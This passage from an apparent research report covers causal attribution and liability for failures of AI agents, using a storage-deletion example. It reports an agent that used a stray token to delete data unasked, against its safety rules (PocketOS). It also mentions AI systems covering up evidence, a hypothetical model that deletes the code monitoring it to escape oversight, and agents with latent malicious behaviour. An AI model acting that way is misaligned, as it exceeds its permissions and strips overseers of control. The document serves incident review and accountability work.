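Scores on a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, are much higher. Deng and colleagues reached 80.3% on 300 of its text-based runs, and Jin and colleagues reached 91.4% on 1,251 runs after training on other runs from the same benchmark. These results are weak evidence of accuracy on unplanned incidents, because the benchmark's creators inserted the errors deliberately and random guessing was right 25.7% of the time in Jin and colleagues' test.

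Noticing that something went wrong does not identify the decisive error. In one of Deng and colleagues' examples, a web-browsing agent retrieved a table of films at step 12, a second agent compared it with another list at step 16, and the team gave a wrong count at step 19. The table was correct, but the second agent had overlooked *Demon Slayer* in tenth place, so the error was at step 16. A provenance graph would link all three steps but would not show which one misused its input. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) found that telling a model which steps depended on which had mixed results, but that adding a check of how each step used its sources raised accuracy by 2.4 to 3.4 points.

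Models that read logs also tend to blame the step where an error becomes visible. Xia, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Broke the System?*, found that the models often wrongly blamed agents with late roles such as verification, where earlier mistakes tend to surface. Those agents were also among the most frequent actual causes of failure, so a model that blames them by habit can seem good at finding the cause.

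Who&When targets the earliest step whose correction would have helped, while Shah's rule picks the latest step where a fresh choice still helps. These can be different steps in the same run without either being wrong. Some failures also have several causes. The method in *SIRCA* (2026) can return a set of steps and needs an extra stage to reduce the set to one for benchmarks like Who&When.

Several of these methods include a "counterfactual" check, but usually a language model only predicts how the corrected run would have gone. If the model's only information about the storage service is the documentation, it will predict that the backups survived the deletion. If an investigator includes the loss in the prompt, the model will probably identify the right call, since the log contains only one deletion. But it would be inferring this from timing and general knowledge, which would be harder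 if the agent had deleted forty volumes that week.

### Checking a diagnosis by replay

Canale and Soulis score a diagnosis by whether it fixes the run. A model reads a failed run and names one step and one replacement action. The software restores the environment to its state just before that step, carries out the replacement and lets the original agent continue. It does this five times, and another five times with the agent's original action as a control:

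causal repair = success rate with the replacement − success rate with the original action

The control matters because an agent sometimes succeeds on a second try without any help.

The test used 62 failures in a simulated back office of an online shop, with an average of 66 steps per run. The best of 13 models, Grok 4.7, scored 51.3 points on causal repair, but none of the differences between models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. There were five failures that no model could repair. Forcing a strong model to intervene at the last step lowered its score by 17.1 points. This drop is reassuring because Canale and Soulis cite evidence that always naming the last step is correct 67% to 96% of the time on existing label-based test suites.

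A successful repair does not necessarily identify the cause. The storage agent could have prevented the loss by copying the production database before it deleted anything, and a replay with that step added would count as a successful repair. Making a copy first is good advice, but nobody requested one, so it would be odd to call its absence the agent's mistake.

This method also needs an environment that the investigator can rewind. Before each intervention, the software replays every recorded action and checks that each result matches the original byte for byte. The simulated shop passes this check because its entire state is a data structure on the researchers' computer. A remote storage service does not let its customers rewind its entire state.

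### Sharing an effect among joint causes

Any one of three changes would have prevented the loss of the backups: not running the deletion, storing the backups elsewhere, or keeping a separate copy. Each factor therefore has an effect of 1 when tested alone. These effects add up to 3, but there was only one loss, so they can't be used as shares of it.

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, solves this by averaging each factor's credit over all the orders in which the factors could be added. For each order, the calculation starts with none of the factors present and adds them one at a time, crediting each with the change in the outcome when it is added. In the storage example, the outcome changes only once all three factors are present, so whichever is added last gets all the credit. Each factor comes last in two of the six possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3.

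For n factors, the formula is

φ_i = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ], over all sets S of factors other than i

Here v(S) is the outcome when only the factors in S are present, |S| is the number of factors in S, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the factors in S arrive before i. Only the set containing both other factors contributes to the deletion's value, which is 2! × 0! / 3! = 1/3. The factors' values always add up to the total effect, which here is 1.

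Shah uses the same idea for steps that cause a failure together. Keeping a step as it happened counts as its presence, and redrawing it counts as its absence. In one synthetic test, the run failed only if two steps both went wrong, and the published total of 0.91 implies that each redrawn step went wrong 30% of the time. The failure rate is then 1 with both steps kept, 0.3 with one kept and 0.09 with neither. The exact Shapley value of each step is

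½ × (0.3 − 0.09) + ½ × (1 − 0.3) = 0.455

Shah's software estimated effects of 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps, and about 0 for a third, irrelevant step. The simpler test overcounts here because redrawing the first step also redraws the second. It gives effects of 0.91 for the first step and 0.70 for the second, a total of 1.61.

Shapley values also help when either of two causes would have been enough. Suppose a script would have deleted the same volume that night if the agent had not. Removing either one alone would not prevent the loss. The Shapley values are 1/12 for the agent, 1/12 for the script, and 5/12 each for the backups' location and the lack of a copy. The agent still gets some credit for the loss, but much less than before, because the loss would have happened without it.

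These numbers are less objective than they look, because they depend on how the investigator lists the factors. "The backups were on the same volume" could be split into two factors, that the service put them there and that its deletion program did not check for them. Each of the four factors would then get 1/4, so the service's share would rise from 1/3 to 1/2 even though the incident is the same. A Shapley value also does not depend on what anyone knew or should have done, so it is a poor measure of blame.

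A run of 50 steps has 2⁵⁰ possible sets of steps, or about a quadrillion, and each needs several reruns. Testing them all is impractical, so Shah samples random orders within a fixed budget and reports confidence intervals. Some combinations may also make little sense, such as keeping the call that deletes `vol-test-7` after a redrawn plan has chosen a different volume.

### Effects that pass through other agents

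If the storage service uses its own AI agent, the operator's agent can cause a loss by influencing that agent's decisions. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou et al., 2023) proposes a way to isolate this influence. The method leaves an action unchanged, makes selected other agents respond as if it had changed, and measures the difference in the outcome.

Suppose the service keeps one copy of the backups on the test volume and a second copy as a snapshot on another disk. Deleting the volume destroys the first copy. A clean-up agent then notices that the snapshot's volume no longer exists, and removes the snapshot. There are four combinations to consider:

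| Test volume | Clean-up agent responds as if the volume were | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | Kept | Both copies survive |
| Kept | Deleted | The copy on the volume survives |
| Deleted | Kept | The snapshot survives |
| Deleted | Deleted | The backups are lost |

Changing only the clean-up agent's response causes no loss, and neither does changing only the volume. Both parts of the effect are 0, yet the total effect is 1, because the loss requires both. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024) relates the parts to the total by measuring one of them in reverse:

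total effect = effect through other agents − reverse effect through the environment

The reverse effect is the change in loss from the last row when the volume is restored but the clean-up agent still removes the snapshot. The loss falls from 1 to 0, so the reverse effect is −1 and the total is 0 − (−1) = 1.

If the service had kept only the snapshot, the whole effect of the deletion would have passed through the clean-up agent. An investigator could then also examine that agent's decision and ask why it removed the snapshot without checking whether it was the last copy. If an ordinary program had destroyed the backups as part of the deletion, the operator's loss would have been the same, but there would be no second decision to examine.

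The two middle rows are hard to fill in because nobody saw how the clean-up agent would have responded to a volume that still existed, or what it would have done if somebody had misled it. Triantafyllou and colleagues acknowledge that one generally cannot determine agent-specific effects from data without a further assumption about the system's hidden randomness.

### Replaying a call to somebody else's tool

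A replay of the storage agent needs a reply each time the agent calls the service. The calls can't go to the real service, because each rerun might delete something else. A rerun also couldn't reproduce the original deletion, since those backups are already gone. That leaves three ways to supply the replies.

| Source of the reply | What a replay can establish | What it misses in the storage example |
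|---|---|---|
| The recorded response | How often the agent would send the same request, and how the reply influenced its later steps | The reply "success" does not mention the backups, and there is no recorded reply to a different request |
| A simulated tool | What the agent would do with any request, and what would follow if the simulation were accurate | A simulation based on the documentation leaves the backups in place |
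| The provider's test copy | What the real software does in response to a changed request | The disk supplier's systems, unless the supplier also provides a copy |

Reusing a recorded response is the safest option, but it applies in the fewest cases. The response is valid only if the agent sends the same request and the service is in the same state, so it becomes less useful as the rerun departs from the original. For example, if a redrawn step makes the agent copy the database first, the same deletion still returns "success" but no longer destroys the only backups. Xia and colleagues note that changing one step often changes later prompts and tool results too, which can make replays unstable.

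A simulated tool can answer every request, but its answers are only as accurate as its author's knowledge of the real tool. *WhatIf* (2026), a paper on robotics, notes that an earlier method, which replays a recorded run with different decisions, also needs a correct causal simulator. Running a simulator based on the documentation a thousand times would give a very narrow confidence interval, but it would not correct any errors the simulator inherited from the documentation.

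Only the provider's test copy can be used to test how the deletion affects the backups, and only if it matches the service as it was at the time. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), a survey, identifies hidden state, irreversible operations and changing external services as general limits on such comparisons. An investigator would need the random seeds and snapshots of the environment, which a text log cannot replace.

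An operator without a test copy can still use a replay to see how often the agent would send the deletion, and a receipt to see what that deletion destroyed. Together, these are enough to assess the harm in reruns where the agent sends the original request under the original conditions.

### Why an unseen response leaves a range

In the earlier table, the agent lost the backups in 60% of reruns from step 3, assuming every rerun revealed the outcome. Suppose instead that the operator has only the log and a receipt. Of 100 reruns, 60 send the original deletion, 25 stop to ask a person, and 15 delete another volume, `vol-test-9`. The receipt shows the outcome for the first group, and the second group deletes nothing. For the other 15, nobody knows whether `vol-test-9` also held something the operator needed.

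If deleting `vol-test-9` is harmless, 60 of the 100 reruns end in a serious loss, and the effect of redrawing step 3 is 40 points. If deleting it causes an equally serious loss, 75 reruns end in one, and the effect is 25 points. The correct result is therefore a range from 25 to 40 points. More reruns would give a better estimate of how often the agent chooses `vol-test-9`, but they would not show what happens when it is deleted. A single test by the provider might show that.

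Good statistics about the service can also leave a range for the probability that a different request would have prevented the harm. Suppose the provider offers a `detach_first` option, and trials on similar customers show that backups disappear in 60% of ordinary deletions and 30% of deletions with the option. If the agent sent an ordinary deletion and the operator lost its backups, these rates don't give a single probability that the option would have saved them.

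Among 100 such customers, an ordinary deletion would destroy the backups of 60, and a deletion with the option would destroy those of 30. The 30 might all be among the 60, in which case the option would have saved the backups of only half of the 60. Or the 30 might all be among the other 40, in which case it would have saved the backups of all 60. The trial results are consistent with both possibilities, because each customer's deletion happened only one way. So the probability that the option would have saved this operator's backups is between 50% and 100%.

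Triantafyllou and colleagues assume noise monotonicity, which would narrow this to one number. Here it means roughly that any customer who would lose backups with the option would also lose them without it. The 30 are then all among the 60, and the answer is 50%. The assumption may be plausible for an option designed to make deletions safer, but the trials can't confirm it.

Running both kinds of deletion on a test copy, from the same starting point, could settle the question. The provider would need a record of that starting point from before the original deletion. A full snapshot would contain the backups, so the operator could restore them and would need an investigation much less. A cheaper and more realistic record would list what was on each volume and which clean-up jobs were due, without the data, which would be enough to work out what a different request would have destroyed.

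## Dividing responsibility among operator, developer and tool provider

Who should pay for a loss depends on what caused it, and also on what each party knew, what it could have done and what it owed the others. In the storage example, an investigator might identify three causes: the deletion, where the service stored the backups, and the lack of a separate copy. The salesperson who signed the operator up also contributed, because the operator would still have its backups if it had never become a customer, but nobody would ask the salesperson to pay for the loss.

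### What counts as an actual cause

Courts often start with the but-for test, under which an event caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without the event. This works for the storage example but fails when either of two events would have been enough to cause the harm. Suppose deleting the volume sets off two programs, one at the storage service and one at its disk supplier. Either would have destroyed the backups on its own, and both do so at the same moment. Stopping only one would not have saved the backups, so under the test, neither program caused their loss.

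Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, proposed a definition that covers such cases, using structural causal models. In a given model, an event is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

- **AC1:** The event and the outcome both happened.
- **AC2:** There is some contingency, meaning a way of setting other variables, under which the outcome depends on the event. If the event still happens, the outcome must still occur under that contingency, even if only some of those variables change and any of the others keep their actual values.
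- **AC3:** The event includes nothing superfluous. "Deleting the volume and writing a log entry" is not a cause if deleting the volume is enough.

The service's program is an actual cause of the loss of the backups because, under the contingency that the supplier's program does not run, the backups disappear if the service's program runs and survive if it doesn't. By the same argument, the supplier's program is also an actual cause.

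The order of events can change this result. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock shatters it just before Billy's would have. Most people would call only Suzy's throw a cause. The definition gives the same answer only if the model has separate variables for whose rock hit the bottle. Similarly, if the service's program destroys the backups at noon and the supplier's program finds nothing left to delete an hour later, an investigator has to model which program removed them. Halpern and Pearl consider this dependence on the model an advantage, because people can then argue about which model better represents what happened.

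Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, later restricted the contingencies to ones that hold other variables at their actual values. Under this version, each of the two simultaneous deletions is only part of a cause, which consists of both together. Beckers (2021), in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, says the Halpern-Pearl definitions are by far the most influential but have been severely criticized. That dispute does not affect the original storage example, because Halpern proves that every but-for cause is a cause under all three versions of the definition.

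### Degrees of responsibility

Something either is a cause or is not, so causation alone does not distinguish a voter in a landslide from one in an election decided by a single vote. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, introduced a measure that does:

degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other variables that would have to change before the outcome depended on the event. Anything that is not a cause has responsibility 0. If a candidate wins 6–5, each supporter's vote is decisive, so k is 0 and each supporter has responsibility 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other people would have to switch sides before any one vote mattered, so k is 5 and each voter has responsibility 1/6.

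The table applies the measure to the storage example and to the version with two simultaneous deletions.

| Factor | Original example | Two programs destroy the backups |
|---|---|---|
| The agent deletes the volume | 1 | 1 |
| The storage service destroys the backups with it | 1 | 1/2 |
| The disk supplier also destroys the backups | – | 1/2 |
| The operator has no separate copy | 1 | 1 |

If the service's program runs first and the supplier's finds nothing to delete, the supplier's program has responsibility 0. The service's program has responsibility 1 if an investigator may consider a case where the supplier's program runs but fails to remove backups that still exist, and 1/2 if that case seems too unrealistic to consider.

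These numbers are not shares of the loss, as Shapley values are. Chockler and Halpern suggest "degree of criticality" might have been a better name.

The measure also halves the storage service's responsibility if its supplier is equally careless. Chockler and Halpern point out that American tort law, which covers compensation for wrongful harm, often does not allow this reduction. Under joint and several liability, which many states now limit, the owner of property that two people destroyed can recover its full value from whichever of them can pay.

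The measure also does not reflect the size of each contribution. Chockler and Halpern suggest weighting the variables, and give the example of a porch that can hold 999 pounds and collapses when one person puts 900 pounds of garbage on it and another puts 100. They say that each person has responsibility 1/2 without weights. But removing either load would have saved the porch, so by their own definition each has responsibility 1, with or without weights. Weights would help if the porch could hold only 50 pounds, giving the two people responsibilities of 0.9 and 0.1.

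### Blame depends on what a party believed

A party can be fully responsible in this sense for an outcome it had no reason to expect. Chockler and Halpern therefore define blame separately, as the degree of responsibility that a party should have expected its action to have:

blame = Σ Pr(situation) × responsibility in that situation

The sum covers every situation that the party considered possible before it acted.

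Suppose the agent thought there was a 5% chance that the service would also destroy the backups and, independently, a 50% chance that the operator had no separate copy. The deletion causes a loss only if both are true, in which case its responsibility for the loss is 1. The agent's blame is therefore 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025.

The provider knew where it had put the backups. If it thought this customer had a 60% chance of deleting the volume and a 50% chance of having no other copy, its expected probability of a loss, and so its blame, is 0.3. The operator knew it had no separate copy. If it expected the agent to delete the volume and put the chance of a hidden deletion at 5%, its blame for not making a copy is 0.05. The provider has twelve times as much blame as the agent, although the factors behind the loss all have responsibility 1.

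These numbers depend on which beliefs are used to calculate them. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern (2014) discusses a doctor who gives a patient a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. The doctor might not be to blame given what he actually believed, but a court may be more interested in what he should have known. If the storage service had documented the destruction of the backups and the agent had not read the warning, using the belief the agent should have had would raise its blame from 0.025 to 0.5.

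The formula does not specify how much a party should have found out. If it counted only what a party actually believed, a provider could reduce its blame by never checking where its backups were. It is probably reasonable to expect a storage company to know what its deletion program destroys, but not to expect a customer's agent to discover this when the documentation doesn't mention it.

Responsibility can also be assessed using beliefs formed after a loss, which may be more useful for setting compensation. Chockler and Halpern discuss a farmer whose insecticide raises a neighbour's chance of catching a cold from 20% to 30%. If a cold costs $300, the insecticide's expected harm is $30 before anyone is ill. Once the neighbour has a cold, the chance that the insecticide caused it is one in three, which suggests damages of $100. This assumes that the insecticide never prevents a cold, an assumption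 similar to noise monotonicity.

### Alternatives and their cost

Blame in this sense does not consider whether a party had a reasonable alternative. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, compare an action with each alternative a′:

blameworthiness relative to a′ = δ × (M − extra cost of a′) / M

Here δ is how much less likely the bad outcome would have been under a′. M is a number larger than the cost of any option, and a larger M makes cost matter less. If a′ costs no more than the original action, the extra cost is 0. A party's overall blameworthiness is the highest value across all the alternatives.

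Suppose that M is 100 and the storage provider had two alternatives. A warning in the documentation would have cost 1 and reduced the chance of a loss from 0.3 to 0.1, which gives 0.2 × 0.99 = 0.198. Storing every backup on a separate disk would have cost 60 and removed the risk, which gives 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. The provider's blameworthiness is the larger value, 0.198, which comes from omitting the warning.

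In both papers, judging each party separately can make everyone look nearly blameless. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe fishermen who each expect the others to overfish, so no one fisherman could save the stock by holding back. Each bears little blame, even though the group could easily have prevented the collapse. Software companies can end up in a similar position if the provider assumes that customers keep their own copies, the operator assumes that the provider protects its backups, and the developer assumes that the operator limits what the agent can reach. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest using degrees of responsibility and blame to divide the group's blame among its members, but leave the details to further research.

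### Can an AI agent bear the blame?

These formulas don't require the party to be a person, so an investigator who can estimate an agent's beliefs can calculate a score for it too. The agent's score of 0.025 suggests that its decision was reasonable given what it knew, so retraining the model would probably do little to prevent another loss. But an agent has no money to pay compensation, and *Operational Agency* (2026), a legal paper, notes that autonomous agents also lack legal personhood.

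*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) suggests corporate law as a precedent for harm caused by groups of agents, because it holds a firm liable as a single entity rather than its individual employees. But a firm has assets and people who control it, which a group of agents belonging to different companies would lack unless somebody set up a fund and an organisation for them.

For now, responsibility for an agent's actions has to fall on the people and companies behind it. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) proposes scoring how much each component causally contributed to a harm, then assigning responsibility using a list of which party answers for each component. This would work well for the storage service's deletion program, which clearly belongs to the service. It is less helpful for the decision to call that program, because the developer trained the model and the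 operator gave it the task and access. Whoever writes the list has to choose between them, and that choice is what the parties are most likely to dispute.

### The operator

An operator decides to use an agent, controls what it can access and benefits from its work. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that an operator should also expect serious mistakes, because published incidents show agents exceeding their instructions and taking irreversible actions. Foreseeability concerns the kind of harm, so an operator isn't excused just because nobody predicted the agent's exact action. The paper cites *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), in which a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

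In *Mobley v Workday* (2024), a US court allowed a claim against the vendor of an AI screening tool to proceed on the theory that the vendor had acted as the employer's agent. The case therefore supports holding vendors responsible at least as much as it supports holding operators responsible.

The operator's best reply is that it can foresee a danger without being able to prevent it. In the storage example, the agent stayed within its permissions and the documentation contained no warning, so closer supervision would not have helped. However, the operator could have kept a backup with another company without knowing how the service worked. It seems fair to expect a business to keep such a backup, but not to discover every hidden effect of every tool.

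PocketOS could also have kept a recent backup elsewhere, which would have shortened its outage whatever caused the deletion. The company is harder to blame for the token's excessive permissions, since Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's interface did not make the right choice obvious.

### The model's developer

A developer can change a model's behaviour for every operator at once and can test it before release. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes two legal theories that scholars have proposed for holding AI companies liable: product liability for a defective design, and unjust enrichment, under which a court can make a company give up profits it gained unjustly at other people's expense. Unjust enrichment is one of the few approaches that consider who benefited, which none of the formulas above do. According to the paper, no established doctrine covers failures by autonomous agents.

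People also tend to hold developers responsible. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports experiments in which participants still considered the developer a cause of the harm when the AI had played the main causal role. They judged a developer that ignored its evaluation results for profit about the same as one that had never run the evaluations. Adding the developer to the story lowered participants' ratings of the human user, although the user's actions were the same. These results may help predict how a jury would react, but they are weak evidence about who should pay.

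A developer can reply that it doesn't know which tools, credentials and data an operator will connect to its model. In the storage example, even an excellent model might have deleted the volume. If developers had to pay whenever a model relied on incomplete documentation, they would in effect be insuring other software companies against those companies' mistakes.

This reply is much less convincing for PocketOS. Its agent used a stray token to delete data without being asked, which would have been wrong even if the API had worked as the agent expected. Crane also says the agent listed the safety rules it had broken. If that is accurate, the agent had suitable instructions and did not follow them, though a model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence. Responsibility for this failure could fall on Anthropic, which trained the model, or on Cursor, which built the agent. The public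 accounts do not show which company could more easily have prevented it.

### The tool provider

The provider usually knows most about what a call does, and it can protect every customer with one change. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues more generally that whoever receives a request or a result is responsible for accepting it. A tool that receives a deletion request is therefore responsible for allowing the access. But the same principle makes the AI agent responsible for accepting the model's recommendation and the tool's reply, so it gives every party some responsibility without determining how much.

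A provider can reply that it did what an authenticated customer asked. Deployment scripts depend on providers doing so, and a provider cannot tell whether a customer wants to keep some data. This is a good defence of carrying out the request, but not of effects that the customer didn't request and the provider didn't disclose, such as the destruction of the backups in the storage example.

Railway's position was better than the storage service's because its documentation did mention the loss of backups. But the API's original lack of a deletion delay is harder to excuse, because Railway's dashboard already had one and the company quickly extended it to the API, so it was apparently easy to add.

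The best precautions differ between the two cases:

| Precaution | Party | Would it have helped in the storage example? | Would it have helped PocketOS? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a recent copy with another company | Operator | Yes | Yes, by shortening the outage |
| Train the model not to use credentials it finds by chance | Developer | No, because the agent had permission | Yes, if the training worked |
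| Delay deletions by 48 hours | Provider | Only if somebody noticed in time | Yes |
| List everything a deletion will destroy and ask for confirmation | Provider | Yes, if somebody checked the list | Probably |

In the storage example, most of the responsibility should fall on the provider, and some on the operator for having no other copy. The case against the developer is weak. At PocketOS, each party could have taken a reasonable precaution, so blaming only one would be a mistake.

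### Product liability in the European Union

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), Directive 2024/2853, makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault. It entered into force on 8 December 2024, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. The new rules apply to products placed on the market or put into service after that date, according to Mondaq's *Radical Changes to Europe's Product Liability Rules Adopted*. Older products remain under the 1985 rules.

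The Directive treats software, including software used over the internet, as a product and providers of AI systems as manufacturers. It also covers the destruction of data. But only natural persons can claim, and the Directive excludes data used for professional purposes, even if the owner also uses it privately. The operator in the storage example therefore could not use the Directive to recover the cost of its production backups. Neither could PocketOS, whose loss also occurred before the Directive applied.

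A private customer would be in a better position. Suppose a woman asks an agent to free some space, and the storage service destroys the only copies of her family photos. The Directive covers the cost of recovering or restoring them. If she could retrieve another copy for free, she might have no material loss to compensate.

A claimant would have to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* defines a defective product as one that lacks the safety a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court should consider how the manufacturer presented the product and the foreseeable effects of other products that people are likely to connect to it. A storage company that offers tools to AI agents should therefore consider what those agents are likely to do with them.

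The customer may have no evidence of what happened inside the service, so the Directive makes this easier in the following ways:

1. **Disclosure.** If she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence it holds.
2. **Consequences of refusal.** If the company does not comply, the court must presume that the product was defective.
3. **Typical damage.** If she proves a defect, and the damage is of a kind that typically follows from it, the court must presume that the defect caused the damage.
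4. **Technical complexity.** If she would still face excessive difficulty proving a defect or its causal link to the damage, for example because the software is so complex, she only has to show that it is likely. The court then presumes the rest.

The company can rebut each of these presumptions. They are a sensible response to hidden side effects because they put pressure on whoever has the records. But a company can disclose only the evidence it has. If the storage service never recorded which backups its deletion program removed, a disclosure order would not produce that information, and the customer would have to rely on the presumption for complex cases.

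She might also be able to claim against the agent's manufacturer if the storage tool counts as a component of the agent. The maker of a defective component can be liable, and so can the manufacturer that controls the finished product. Under the Directive, a manufacturer controls a third party's component or related service if it agrees to the integration or presents the item as part of its own product. Making a connection technically possible is not enough. The manufacturer of an agent that can connect to any MCP server would therefore probably not be liable for all of those servers, but it might be liable for a storage tool it advertises as a built-in feature.

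The Directive does not cover free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity. If a company builds a free MCP server into a paid agent, an injured customer can hold the company liable for a defect in the server, but not the volunteer who wrote it.

### California's rule on autonomous AI

California took a narrower approach with *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), which added section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code. The governor approved the bill on 13 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts.

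California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. If California law applied and one of PocketOS's rental customers sued, neither PocketOS nor Anthropic nor Cursor could avoid liability just by saying that the agent had acted on its own.

The law removes this defence but does not make anyone automatically liable. Under California's general negligence rule, a plaintiff still has to show a lack of ordinary care. A defendant can raise other defences and present evidence about causation and foreseeability. PolicyRisk's *California AB 316* adds that parties can present evidence about the fault of other people or companies.

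The operator in the storage example could therefore argue that it had no reason to expect a deletion to destroy its backups, and that the provider was at fault for not disclosing that it would. These arguments depend on what each party knew and what else it could have done, as do the formulas for blame.

The section probably would not affect the storage provider if its deletion program is ordinary software. The provider would not have developed, modified or used the agent, so it could still argue that the customer's agent caused the loss, but it would have to answer evidence about its own design.

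### Contract terms that shift the loss

The operator and its storage provider have a contract, which may matter more to a business than either of these laws. The EU Directive leaves contractual claims to national law. A contract can allocate a loss in several ways:

- A **liability cap** limits how much one party can recover from the other, often to the fees paid over some period.
- An **exclusion** rules out compensation for certain losses, such as lost data or lost profits.
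- A **backup obligation** makes the customer responsible for keeping its own copies.
- An **indemnity** requires one party to cover claims that outsiders bring against the other.

Suppose the storage operator pays the provider €3,000 a year, their contract caps the provider's liability at one year's fees, and recreating the lost backups and the data in them costs €200,000. Even if the operator proves the provider was entirely at fault, it recovers €3,000 and bears the other €197,000.

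The cap also weakens the provider's reason to prevent the loss. A warning that reduces the chance of a loss from 0.3 to 0.1 would save the provider an expected €600 with the cap and €40,000 without it. If the warning cost €1,000, a provider that considered only its own liability would not publish it unless the cap were removed. Concern for its reputation might also lead the provider to publish the warning, but probably not if customers rarely discover what destroyed their backups.

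A better contract would require the provider to pay for losses from effects it had not declared, up to a much higher limit, and leave the customer to bear losses from effects the provider had clearly declared before the call. The provider would then have a financial reason to find out what its software does. The contract would have to require specific declarations, such as a list of the volumes and backups that a deletion will remove, so that the provider could not simply declare that every call might destroy everything. Small customers can rarely negotiate such terms, so they may have to choose another provider or pay for a second copy of their data.

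A contract also has limited effect on people who did not sign it. A liability cap agreed between PocketOS and Railway, for example, would not normally limit what a rental firm could claim from PocketOS. If PocketOS had to compensate that firm in full but could recover only a capped amount from Railway, PocketOS would bear the difference. Under the EU Directive, a manufacturer also cannot use a contract to exclude its liability to an injured person, so the customer who lost her family photos could still claim even if she had accepted terms that said otherwise.

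## Reviewing an incident afterwards

Courts, insurers and engineers trying to prevent a repeat all need an account of what happened, assembled from records that several companies hold. The order of the work matters because some evidence disappears within hours or days, and a hasty repair can destroy more.

### Seven steps

| Step | Record it needs | Who holds it | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|---|
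| 1. Stop further effects | Active credentials and pending jobs | Operator and provider | Data may keep disappearing during the review |
| 2. Preserve volatile records | The agent's context, memory, prompts and tool definitions | Operator and developer | Nobody can establish what information the agent had |
| 3. Obtain the provider's records | Changes made, onward requests and software version | Provider and its suppliers | The trail ends at the reply "success" |
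| 4. Rebuild the timeline | Times and trace IDs | Every company in the chain | The order of events is partly guesswork |
| 5. Establish the changes | Lists of the data before and after, and of what the task allowed | Provider for the data, operator for the task | Some side effects stay hidden |
| 6. Test causes | A run that someone can replay, and a test copy of the service | Operator, developer and provider | The review has explanations but can't test them |
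| 7. Assign repairs | The findings, and who controls each component | All the parties | Repairs may go to the wrong component |

Switching off the agent may not stop the damage, because a script or another agent may hold the same token. For the worse case of an agent with hidden malicious behaviour, *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recommends revoking the credentials of agents and automated programs, cutting outgoing connections and making shared storage read-only. These measures work even before anyone knows the cause. After an accidental loss, the operator should also make a new backup and ask the provider to suspend any scheduled deletions. Copies that the customer cannot see may still exist, as they did at PocketOS, and a routine clean-up could remove them.

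For the second step, the same paper lists what investigators should save or hash, including the model, the prompts, the tool definitions, the memory databases and the policy settings. An operator that rents its model can't save the model, but it can save the rest and note the model's version. It should also keep a copy of the tool's documentation, because the provider may correct it after the incident. The agent should not be able to write to any of these copies. An October 2026 post listed in *Updates* from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, argues that monitoring tools are now security-critical because AI systems have started to cover up evidence.

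The operator should give the provider the trace ID, the volume identifier and the period in question. It should ask the provider to keep its logs before asking for copies, since the logs may be deleted before a dispute over access is settled. It should also ask for the original entries rather than a written explanation, because a support engineer who relies on the documentation would probably say that the deletion removed only the volume.

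Clocks at different companies may be set to different times. If the operator's log shows that the agent sent a request at 14:02:11 and the provider's log shows that it arrived at 14:01:40, the provider's clock is at least 31 seconds behind the operator's. The reviewer can use requests like this one, which both companies logged, to line up the remaining entries.

The timeline should continue past the harm to record when somebody noticed it and told those affected. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to Philadelphia's police in July 2026. Anthropic detected it in late September, and the police learned of this in early October. The police criticised the delay of roughly two months, which a timeline ending in July would have omitted.

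Reviewers test possible causes by replaying the run, or the service's side of it, where possible. The result affects which repair to choose. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* gives the example of a model that deletes the code that monitors it. If the model was confused, perhaps because it was trying to make the system faster, a simple filter that holds destructive commands for approval should be enough. If it meant to escape monitoring, it would find a way around the filter, and the developer would need stronger and more expensive measures.

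Every repair needs an owner and a test that fails before the repair and passes afterwards. For a hidden deletion, the test might place a dummy backup on a volume, delete the volume and check whether the backup survives.

### The storage example, with and without the provider's records

Suppose the operator in the storage example tests its backups every Sunday. The test on 1 November 2026 succeeds, the agent deletes `vol-test-7` on Tuesday 3 November, and the test on 8 November fails. Between the two tests, the agent made 300 calls, 12 of which deleted something.

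In the better case, the provider cooperates. The operator revokes the agent's token, copies the production database to another company, asks the provider to suspend deletions on the account, and saves the agent's log and the documentation page. The provider searches its records for the 12 trace IDs and finds one job that removed both `vol-test-7` and the production backups. The records also show that the provider had moved those backups onto the test volume on 20 October, when another disk was failing.

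The service's engineers then recreate the arrangement with dummy data. Deleting the volume destroys the backups again, but the backups survive if the engineers first move them to another volume. The service changes its program to block the deletion of any volume that holds backups of something else, corrects the documentation, and looks for other customers whose backups it moved that day. The operator starts keeping a second copy elsewhere, and nobody needs to retrain the model.

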